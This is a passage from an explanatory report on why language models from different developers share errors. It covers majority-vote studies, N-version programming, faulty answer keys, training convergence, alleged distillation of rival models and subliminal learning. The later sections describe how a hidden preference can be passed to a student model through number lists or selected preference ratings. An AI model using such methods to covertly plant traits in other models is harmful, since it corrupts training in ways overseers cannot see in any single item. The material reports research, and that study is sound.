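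A majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. Manrique and colleagues attribute the gap to correlated errors. Weak models also contributed, since the 15 models' average accuracy was only 74.6%, almost ten points below the vote's. But 15 models with that average accuracy and independent errors would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time, so correlation lowered the vote's accuracy too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, likewise finds that whole panels fail together more often than their average error correlation predicts.

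On 5 of the 305 questions, all 15 models were wrong, and on 95, all 15 were right. On the other 205, some models were right and others were wrong, so a panel would usually have shown some disagreement. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a user without the answer key could not have known which model to believe.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also from Anthropic. The researchers infer that ability matters more than the developer. But this grouping counts shared right answers as well as shared wrong ones, so strong models would be grouped together even if their mistakes were independent.

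In the natural sciences, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, wrote 1,125 questions around 43 tasks that arise in real research, such as planning how to synthesise a molecule. They compared the leading models of four developers: GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. In chemistry and physics, every pair of models had a correlation above 0.8 between their scores across tasks. The correlations were weakest in materials science, where the models' scores differed sharply on tasks such as working out a crystal's dimensions from X-ray data.

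Models that find the same tasks hard don't necessarily make the same mistakes, because two models can each score 60% on a task and miss different questions. Song and colleagues' more direct evidence comes from a smaller set of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials. All four models made the same mistake on four of the questions.

The researchers also collected the 86 questions on which the leading models did worst. Every standard model scored below 12% on them, which is unsurprising given how the questions were chosen. But GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version of OpenAI's model that costs about twelve times as much to run, correctly answered nine questions that every other model got wrong, including those from rival developers.

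A later benchmark, *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), found more variety in how models go wrong. GPT-5.4 and models from DeepSeek and Qwen mostly failed by applying the wrong operation to the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made that mistake less often, but more often misdescribed how the variables were related. Claude and Gemini might therefore catch some of GPT's mistakes, although an overall tally of error types does not show whether the models failed on the same questions.

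### Models that contradict each other

Other researchers emphasise how often models disagree. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models on the 12,032 questions that Hugging Face's leaderboard uses. Models that were more than 60% accurate gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the questions. On 448 expert-level science questions, the range was 17% to 32%. Yang and Wang conclude that models with similar scores make different mistakes.

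These figures are more consistent with Kim and colleagues' results than they appear. Two independent models that each answer 70% of ten-option questions correctly would disagree on half of them. Pairs that disagree on 16% to 38% of questions do make different mistakes, but they agree considerably more often than independent models of that accuracy would.

Yang and Wang also had eight models re-mark pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme in American schools. The human markers' marks had given an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. The models' marks gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35, so the choice of model could nearly double the programme's apparent benefit. If the human markers were right, all eight models shared a bias that made the effect look too small, though they disagreed about its size.

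Disagreement is even more common on claims that people want checked. Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked systems from five developers to rate recent claims that users had sent to Lenz, a fact-checking company run by Jordanov. All five systems could search the web. They chose among True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False and False, and were not unanimous on 63% of 997 claims. On 23%, at least two systems gave verdicts two or more steps apart, and on 3% one system answered True and another False.

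The 63% figure overstates the conflict. On 40% of claims the verdicts were only one step apart, and the systems used the scale differently. Gemini rated 7% of claims Mostly True, while Perplexity's system gave that rating to 28%. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that a single chatbot isn't enough. Still, a minister would want to know if one system rated a claim True and another rated it Mixed. No single system's confidence would have revealed that difference, since the five systems rated their certainty at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers.

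Shopping questions produced the highest rate of conflict. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports a study by Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims. The company asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 questions, five times each. The answers to 86% of the questions contained a repeatable factual conflict. Each question drew about 40 replies, which gave many chances for a contradiction, and one chatbot could also contradict itself, as Gemini's free version did 29% of the time.

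The chatbots' error rates differed too much for them to have shared most of their errors. Among the paid versions, the rate of costly errors was 54% for Gemini, 21% for Claude, 17% for ChatGPT and 14% for Perplexity. If these are percentages of the same set of questions, Perplexity shared at most about a quarter of Gemini's costly errors.

### Which questions produce shared errors

Models are likely to fail together when they all lack the same information. Only one of the 15 models in the Colombian study correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, which was probably too recent for their training data. Two other questions depended on an administrative resolution that the researchers had not included, and at most one model got each right. All the models also missed two questions whose correct options were "both" and "none", apparently because they tended to choose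 a specific, plausible answer. One of the ten hardest questions had a faulty option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Several models can also make the same mistake when a general rule has local exceptions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Several models presented rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all of it. Someone who compared their answers might have found no conflict, because each left out the same caveat.

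If a question contains a false assumption, every model that receives it can make the same mistake. The consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The allowance is £20,000, but neither chatbot corrected the figure. This is weak evidence that models from different developers share errors, because Copilot has relied heavily on models from OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer.

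Chatbots are more likely to make different errors when the facts change quickly or when they look them up in different places. In Product.ai's study, 15% of the prices the researchers could check were wrong, by a median of $300. A price can be out of date in one chatbot's source and current in another's. Search Engine Journal describes industry data in which Claude wrongly denied or understated products' features 160 times and overstated them 10 times. ChatGPT understated them 70 times and never overstated them, while Gemini overstated them 80 times and understated them 30 times. This may be because Gemini relies more on marketing material and the other two rely more on technical documentation. On such questions, Gemini would be a better check on ChatGPT than Claude would, even though all three come from different developers.

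Different versions of one developer's model can also give different answers. In August 2026, Full Fact reported that Gemini models had repeated recent false claims. Google replied that the charity had tested out-of-date models through a channel for software developers, and that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims.

Borderline claims divide models more than clear-cut ones do. All five systems in Jordanov and colleagues' study agreed about half the time when the majority verdict was True or False, but only 5% of the time when it was Mostly True. At least two systems disagreed on 75% of health claims, compared with 54% of historical ones. The researchers had no answer key, so they could not tell how many of the 365 unanimous verdicts were shared mistakes.

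## Do hard questions and faulty answer keys explain the overlap, and do people do better?

Models from different developers might miss the same exam questions because some questions are harder than others, just as students from different schools do. This could happen even if the models haven't learned the same falsehoods. They may also appear to fail together when the answer key is wrong and both models are right. Some of the overlap that researchers find on exams may therefore come from the exams.

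### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the problem of difficulty long before chatbots. To make critical systems safer, some had separate teams write programs to the same specification, ran them all, and used the majority's output, a method called N-version programming. Sweden's state railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red whenever the two disagreed. The usual safety calculations assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

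In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

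The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities, so the teaching at one university can't explain the shared failures.

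Some of these faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which engineers had already used and corrected in an earlier experiment. When the two researchers asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy.

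### How difficulty makes errors coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that differences in difficulty are enough to produce this pattern. They define the difficulty of an input as the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on a given input is its difficulty squared. Averaging this over all inputs gives the overall rate of joint failure. Independent failures would give the square of the average difficulty instead, and the average of a square exceeds the square of an average by the variance:

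**both wrong = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty**

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in this model programs fail independently only in that case.

The same reasoning applies to advisers. Suppose that on a fifth of questions, 80% of advisers are wrong, and on the rest, only 5% are. The average adviser is wrong 20% of the time, as in the earlier examples. Two advisers are both wrong on 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 13% of questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Their errors have a correlation of 0.56, even though they may never have shared a teacher or a textbook.

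Two models that make the same errors because the questions are hard are no safer to rely on than two that share a false belief, unless the user can tell which questions are hard. But the cause of the overlap affects what the user should do. A person might correctly answer a question that is hard only for language models, while consulting someone else or another model won't help much if the question is hard for everyone.

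Difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense depends on who is answering. If every model repeats a myth because it is common on the web, questions about it are "hard" for models, though a specialist may find them easy. Distinguishing hard questions from mistakes that the models all learned therefore requires measuring difficulty separately from the models' answers.

Difficulty also doesn't explain why models that miss a question choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by guessing at random. But models don't guess at random. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without their passages, 1,200 times each, with the options in random order. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Its choices stayed very uneven even when Bradley removed the question and left only the options.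 If other models lean towards the same options, they will make matching errors on questions that none of them can answer.

### Faulty answer keys

Bradley also compared the answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, an exam used for Hugging Face's leaderboard. All 37 missed 160 of its roughly 12,000 questions. On seven of those, at least 36 models chose the same option. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley considered these cases exceptional and the key usually correct, but they made up most of the cases where the models agreed most strongly on an answer marked wrong.

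Errors in answer keys are common. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, the exam behind the Helm figures, contain errors. Its own audit of Arabic exams removed 5.3% of 69,168 questions. The share removed ranged from 0.6% of one exam to 18.2% of a medical one. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, says that researchers often build new exams out of old ones and copy the errors. MMLU-Pro draws on MMLU, so the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used may share some faulty keys.

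Faulty keys make better models look more alike. Suppose the key to a four-option exam gives a wrong option on 5% of questions. Two models make completely independent errors, and each picks at random among the wrong options when it errs. On a question with a faulty key, two good models will usually both give the true answer, which counts as a matching mistake. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, but the faulty keys remain:

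| True accuracy of each model | Neither answer matches the key | Same answer, when neither matches the key |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 19.0% | 37% |
| 80% | 8.2% | 55% |
| 95% | 5.1% | 91% |

Faulty keys could therefore produce a trend like the one Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found, in which more accurate models err more alike, without any shared misconception. But they can't explain all of it. For models of 60% accuracy, faulty keys raise the match rate only from 33% to 37%. They also can't explain most of the roughly 3,100 Helm questions that the near-identical Google and Writer models both got wrong. If 6.49% of the exam is faulty, that is about 910 questions, which would leave more than 2,000 shared wrong answers.

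For the strongest current models, though, faulty exams may account for most apparent errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists traced 308 apparent errors on six physics exams, mainly by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, and attributed 194 to faulty questions or keys, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On a 50-question exam in condensed matter physics, correcting the questions and keys raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 61% to 87%, Claude Fable 5's from 54% to 85%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 51% to 78%. The original scores would have made the three developers' models appear to share a weakness in physics.

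Medical exams have similar problems. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) put 3,076 questions to 12 models from six developers. All 12 missed 107 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models gave the same answer. One question was whether the Barthel index, a disability score, is by itself an adequate measure of how stroke patients fare. The key was "yes", and all 12 models answered "no". Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked the keys and judged them wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions, but for only 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed with each other.

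If those verdicts are right, the models really failed together on 42 questions, or 1.4% of the total. But the auditor was itself a language model, and may have agreed with the others because it had learned the same mistakes. The researchers did not have clinicians check the verdicts, and they describe the questions as needing review. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) has a similar problem, because it treats leading models' disagreement with the key as a sign that the key may be wrong. That is a good way to find questions worth checking, but models that share a misconception will also disagree with a correct key.

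Even a careful reader may struggle to tell whether a shared answer is a mistake. Four models from different families were all marked wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions in a 2026 study, and *LLMs as a Jury* classed four of those six cases as real shared errors. In one of these errors, every model gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave the same energy per gram. The models had followed a common chemistry convention, and their arithmetic was correct.

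Computer code helps test whether faulty answer keys explain the overlap, because researchers can run a program and see whether it works. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. They took the expected outputs from human-written solutions and dropped problems that allowed more than one valid output. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs of programs still failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. On extreme inputs, such as the largest the problem allowed, 71.8% did, but there were about twice as many of these tests, which makes overlap easier to detect.

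So models fail together even when the answers are reliable. But the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, the reverse of the trend on multiple-choice exams. This fits the idea that faulty answer keys produce part of the exam trend, although writing code also differs from answering exam questions in other ways.

### Nine models and a hundred people

Kohli's study of nine models measured difficulty separately from the models' answers. It used three sets of 1,000 items. For each item, it treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct. In the MNLI and SNLI sets, the models judged how two sentences relate, and in AlphaNLI they chose the more plausible of two explanations.

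| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes of the nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the models' majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Expected accuracy of the majority if only difficulty were shared | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

To obtain the last row, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them. For each model and group, the study counted how often the model gave each answer, depending on which answer was correct. It then simulated votes in which each model answered at random with those frequencies, independently of the others. The simulated models did worse on the same groups of items but had nothing else in common. Their majority was right on 94% of the MNLI items, 22 percentage points more than the real panel.

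Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the real panel's shortfall on MNLI to difficulty, or 13.5% when the items are sorted by difficulty into ten groups instead of three. Across the three sets, between 66% and 87% of the shortfall remained unexplained even with ten groups. Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which kept the error rates and the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between the models' errors. The average error correlation on MNLI fell from 0.39 to 0.06. By Kish's formula, nine models with a correlation of 0.06 would be worth about six independent votes, compared with 2.2 at 0.39.

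Using models from different developers did little to reduce the dependence. Pairs of models from the same developer had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most closely correlated pairs were all from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel of the best model from each of the seven developers provided only 1.93 effective votes. Asking all nine models to reason step by step before answering also reduced the number of effective votes, to 1.94.

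But some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. All nine models were marked wrong on 51 MNLI items. Of these, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on 22 fewer than half of people chose the official answer. On average, 35% of people gave the same answer as the models. In 26 of the 51 cases, the models answered "contradiction" when most people did not. If models apply a stricter idea of contradiction than most people do, the study will count nine errors every time that difference changes the answer, even though no fact about the world shows that the models are wrong.

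Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. They were worth about two on a separate task, choosing the better of two chatbot replies, where the right answer did not come from a vote among 100 people. Land found faulty answer keys in such tasks too, but the models' votes were not independent on any task Kohli tried.

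Human disagreement is also an imperfect guide to what is hard for a model. A sentence that everyone reads the same way might still confuse a model, and items within one group differ in difficulty. Using ten groups instead of three doubled the share of the shortfall that difficulty explained on MNLI, so a better measure might explain more. Measuring difficulty by how many models fail, as Eckhardt and Lee's definition would, would automatically make difficulty account for all the overlap, but would leave unexplained why models from seven developers find the same sentences hard.

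### Would a panel of people be more independent?

Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be worth 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice as many as the models. The study simulated this panel by drawing ten answers at random for each item from those given by 100 people. The estimates therefore describe a panel of strangers from a large crowd, and do not capture how the same few people, perhaps with the same training, would do if they answered every question.

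The study also favours people by treating their majority answer as correct, so a mistake that most of them share doesn't count as an error. On AlphaNLI, which has two options, this means no more than half the people can be wrong on an item. If they are wrong 20% of the time on average, their error correlation can't exceed 0.375, while the models' could in principle reach 1. If Kohli had taken the models' majority answer as correct, the limit would have applied to the models instead. The comparison would be fairer on questions whose answers don't depend on a vote by either group.

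The missile-interceptor task is one such case. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. The agents used models from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They produced 48 programs that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of these also passed all of the million tests that followed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

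That is 3.7 times the expected number, while the students' programs failed together ten times as often as expected. The lower ratio does not necessarily mean that the agents are more independent than people, because it counts every test that at least two programs failed, regardless of how closely the programs' failures matched. Among programs that failed at least once, Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs from different agent systems. In 87 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests. In Knight and Leveson's data, no two programs by students from different universities failed on exactly the same tests.

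Most of the agents' faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they found the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. A vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Over half of the 387 came from a single very poor program, which the other two could outvote.

On this one task, people's mistakes were more varied than those of AI agents, but far from independent. The students had studied at universities on opposite sides of the United States, and their earlier degrees ranged from astronomy to management science, yet about half of the faults in their programs involved two or more programs. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer among them, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, contained several of the common faults.

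A minister's officials may have even more in common than those students. They have often studied the same subjects at the same few universities, and they read the same briefings, much as Dietrich and List's jurors all see only the evidence presented in court. We can't tell from Kohli's crowd of strangers or a class of programmers how strongly such officials' errors are correlated. If the officials all learned the same economic theory, the minister might learn little more from their agreement on a forecast than from agreement between several models.

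An official and a model may check each other better than two officials or two models would, if they find different questions hard. In Eckhardt and Lee's formula, the covariance between the two advisers' difficulties then replaces the variance of difficulty, and it can be negative. Suppose each adviser still has an 80% chance of being wrong on one fifth of questions and a 5% chance on the rest, but their hard fifths don't overlap. They are both wrong on only 1.75% of questions, compared with 4% for independent advisers and 13% for two advisers who find the same questions hard. There is some evidence that people and models differ in this way. On MNLI, the sentences that divided Kohli's models were only loosely related to those that divided people, with a rank correlation of 0.30.

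## Why do separately built models end up alike?

Two models may give the same wrong answer because they learned it from the same text, because their developers rewarded the same kind of answer, or because one model learned from the other. Similar designs may also give them the same weaknesses, and assistants that search the web may have read the same page.

Comparisons of finished models can't easily separate these causes. Kim and colleagues' regression links a shared company or architecture to more matching errors, but models that share an architecture often share training data too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini make closely related forecasting errors. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human ratings and similar architecture as reasons, but could not tell which mattered. Experiments in which researchers train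 models themselves and change one thing at a time provide stronger evidence, though most of those models are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

### The same text and the same false beliefs

Developers all have the same public web to collect pretraining text from. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares models' legal judgments with people's, suggests that many leading models draw on overlapping data from sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. If many sites copy the wrong year for a treaty, models trained on those sites learn to predict the same wrong year.

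Two developers don't even need to share a document for this to happen. Suppose 70% of the people who write about the treaty give the wrong year, the other 30% give the right one, and each developer collects its own large sample of their writing. Because the pretraining penalty is the negative logarithm of a probability, a model that gives the wrong year a probability of q has an average penalty of:

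**average penalty = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)**

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7. A model that gave the right year a probability of 90% would have an average penalty of 1.64, so further training would push it towards the error. Both developers' models therefore end up giving the wrong year a probability of about 70%. If each model picks its answer according to these probabilities, both are wrong 49% of the time. If post-training makes each model always give its most likely answer, both are wrong every time.

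Real models can do better than this. A model can learn that careful historians give a different year than most writers do, and post-training can teach it to answer as those historians would. This only helps where careful writers disagree with most others and the model has seen enough of their work.

There is some evidence that models pick up people's biases. Spiro measured how far the three models overestimated the chance of events in each of five topics, and did the same for people on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release, when forecasters could not have copied it, the two patterns correlated at 0.87. But five topics are very few, and on the 60 questions settled later the correlation was −0.28. The method also makes people and models look somewhat alike because it subtracts the same outcomes from both sets of forecasts. For example, if fewer technologies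 arrived on time than either group expected, both will seem to have overestimated technology.

### What post-training adds

Many researchers have blamed post-training for making chatbots' answers so similar. To find out when the similarity begins, Fortier, Chen and West (*Is Convergence Inevitable?*, 2026) took two families of open models and sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests after each stage of post-training. After the first stage, in which a model learns from examples of good replies, its answers to the same request already read like paraphrases of each other. Later training on preferences and graded tasks made them only slightly more alike.

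The researchers then tested whether those first examples create the similarity or bring out habits from pretraining. They took a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had no post-training and trained it on about 1,000 sample replies, 30 of which were metaphors. When they asked it for a metaphor about time, it most often compared time to a river, although none of the samples mentioned time or rivers.

Next, the researchers added one metaphor for each of five subjects. When this was the comparison the model already used most often, the model used it in 48% to 92% of its answers. When it was the model's sixth most common comparison, the model used it in 1% to 12%. When the researchers added a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, the model ignored it and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

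This is causal evidence, because only the samples changed, and it suggests that post-training mostly strengthens habits a model acquired in pretraining. But it comes from metaphors in one fairly small model. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were also enough to teach it, so post-training can create a new habit through repetition. A developer that rewards cautious answers in thousands of ratings repeats that lesson far more often. The experiment also doesn't show where the model's preference for the river metaphor came from. In a preliminary check, the number of times a metaphor appeared in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which one the model would favour.

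*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that models' answers resemble each other more than people's answers do in 12 of 13 languages, with Basque the exception. It concludes that neither English-centred pretraining nor reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards good answers, can fully explain the similarity. That conclusion seems too strong, because a model could carry patterns it learned in English into other languages.

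Post-training could also make models from different developers alike if the developers use similar human feedback. Developers pay contractors to write and rate answers, and one contractor can serve several developers. The data company Scale AI, for example, has worked for OpenAI, Google and Meta. If raters everywhere prefer confident answers to hesitant ones, models from different developers will all learn to sound more certain than they should. Similar rating instructions could have the same effect even with different raters. These explanations are plausible, but the contracts and instructions are mostly private, so outsiders can't check whether models with the same raters make the same mistakes.

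Public sets of preference ratings are easier to study. Each item contains a request, a reply that a rater preferred and one that the rater rejected. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, logit-linear selection, that can teach a model a preference using only items chosen from an existing set. A researcher first tells a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and measures how much this instruction makes it favour the preferred reply in each item. Suppose the teacher is normally twice as likely to write the preferred reply as the rejected one, and six times as likely under the instruction. The item's score is then ln 6 − ln 2, or about 1.1. The researcher trains another model, the "student", on the highest-scoring items, and the student picks up the preference.

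*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that this works even if the teacher and the student come from different model families. Two developers who train on the same ratings could therefore give their models the same bias without noticing it in any single item. But the researchers selected the items for this purpose, and an ordinary set of ratings might contain many weak preferences that partly cancel out.

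Developers also compete for high scores on the same benchmarks. If they train on similar questions, or keep whichever version of a model scores best, they push their models towards the same answers. The models could even learn the mistakes in a benchmark's answer key. Those answers would count as correct, so the overlap wouldn't show up in the studies of benchmark errors, but a user who asked two of the models would get the same false answer from both.

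### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, is the most direct way for an error to spread. The student learns to predict the teacher's text just as it learned to predict web pages, so it picks up the teacher's false statements along with the true ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but objects to rivals doing it without permission.

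In that announcement, from February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed a further 151 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In a joint advisory the same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese developers of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

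China's commerce ministry said the American government's allegations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind the figures.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi. It alleges that DeepSeek did the same with some requests from users of coding tools. If the claim about Moonshot is true, some people who asked both Claude and Kimi to get a second opinion received both answers from Claude.

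*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) offers a separate check based on writing style. Leading models guessed which developer's AI had written a story, news article or opinion piece. The best guessers named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other developers. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

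The guessers took Kimi for one company's model and Qwen for another's. Guessers with little information about smaller developers might name a famous one by default, but that would not explain why they chose different companies for the two models. The result for Kimi K3 fits the American agencies' claim that Moonshot trained it on data from Claude. The result for Qwen fits less well with Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train the three previous versions. The agencies say that Alibaba copied from both Claude and GPT.

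Some models also name the wrong company when someone asks who made them. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models did this, and they named OpenAI most often. One of the models that named Anthropic came from the French developer Mistral. Similarly, *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that got their maker wrong mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

These slips are weak evidence of distillation. The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT, so a model can learn the phrase even if its developer never copied from OpenAI. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easily confused about whether they were Claude, while four newer models showed confusion in only 4 of 320 trials. A correct name doesn't rule out distillation either. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reports that one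 Qwen model identified itself as Claude, but that Phi-4, which Microsoft openly trained using GPT, was not the model that slipped most. Microsoft had probably removed the names from Phi-4's training data.

AI-written text on the web can unintentionally spread errors. If a popular chatbot gives a wrong date and thousands of people paste its answer into articles, the next web crawl collects them, and every developer that uses the crawl trains on the mistake. Feng and colleagues point out that models now also filter pretraining text, label preferences and judge answers, so one model's biases can shape another's training even if the second is never trained on text the first wrote.

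Distillation can't be the main explanation for all the overlap. None of these accusations concerns copying among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their models write in recognisably different styles. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most closely correlated errors of any pair in Kohli's study. The alleged campaigns also mainly targeted skills such as coding and reasoning. A model trained on answers about software would not learn the wrong year of a treaty from them, unless errors can pass through text on unrelated subjects.

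### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that one model can pass a preference to another through text unrelated to that preference. They called this subliminal learning. In the experiment, as Feng and colleagues describe it, the researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student had never seen the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

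Cloud and colleagues found this only when the teacher and the student started from the same base model. In Tang and colleagues' summary of the explanation, a model's preferences and its choice of numbers depend on the same internal values. If two models start with the same values, adjusting the student to produce numbers more like the teacher's also tends to make it more like the teacher in other ways. A model that starts with different values needs different adjustments to produce those numbers, and these may have nothing to do with owls.

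Later experiments found some transfer between different models, but much less. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of student models, mostly small ones, on number lists from teacher models with a favourite animal. They counted a student as having picked up the preference if it gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students that picked up the preference | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
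|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting values, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting values and order of text | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows cover models from one family, Pythia, and the last covers Pythia and OLMo models teaching each other. The preferences were for animals, trees and colours. Some of the strongest transfers between different models came after so much training that the students got worse at predicting ordinary text.

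Skills also seem to transfer between closely related models but not between families. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model that had learned to count the letters in words wrote answers to ordinary requests. A student model with the same base got better at counting letters after training on those answers, but a student from another family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the hidden signal carried over between two versions of one model but not between families.

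The amount of data and the training method also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argued that the effect came from a shortcut in which researchers train a small set of added values instead of the whole model. Feng and colleagues found that retraining the whole model can also pass on the preference, but needs far more data. With 25,800 number lists, a student trained with the shortcut named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained without it. A developer with millions of a rival's answers has much more data than that, although its base model usually differs from the rival's.

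So hidden signals are unlikely to explain much of the overlap between GPT, Claude and Gemini, which don't share a base model as far as outsiders know. They could matter more when companies build on the same open model. For example, the Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1.

Preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference for one country answered everyday requests, and researchers removed every answer that mentioned the country. Student models from other families still picked up the preference. Follow-up work found that human readers could often detect traces of it in the remaining answers, so for rival developers, the content of a teacher's answers probably matters more than any hidden code in them.

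### Similar designs and a shared picture of the world

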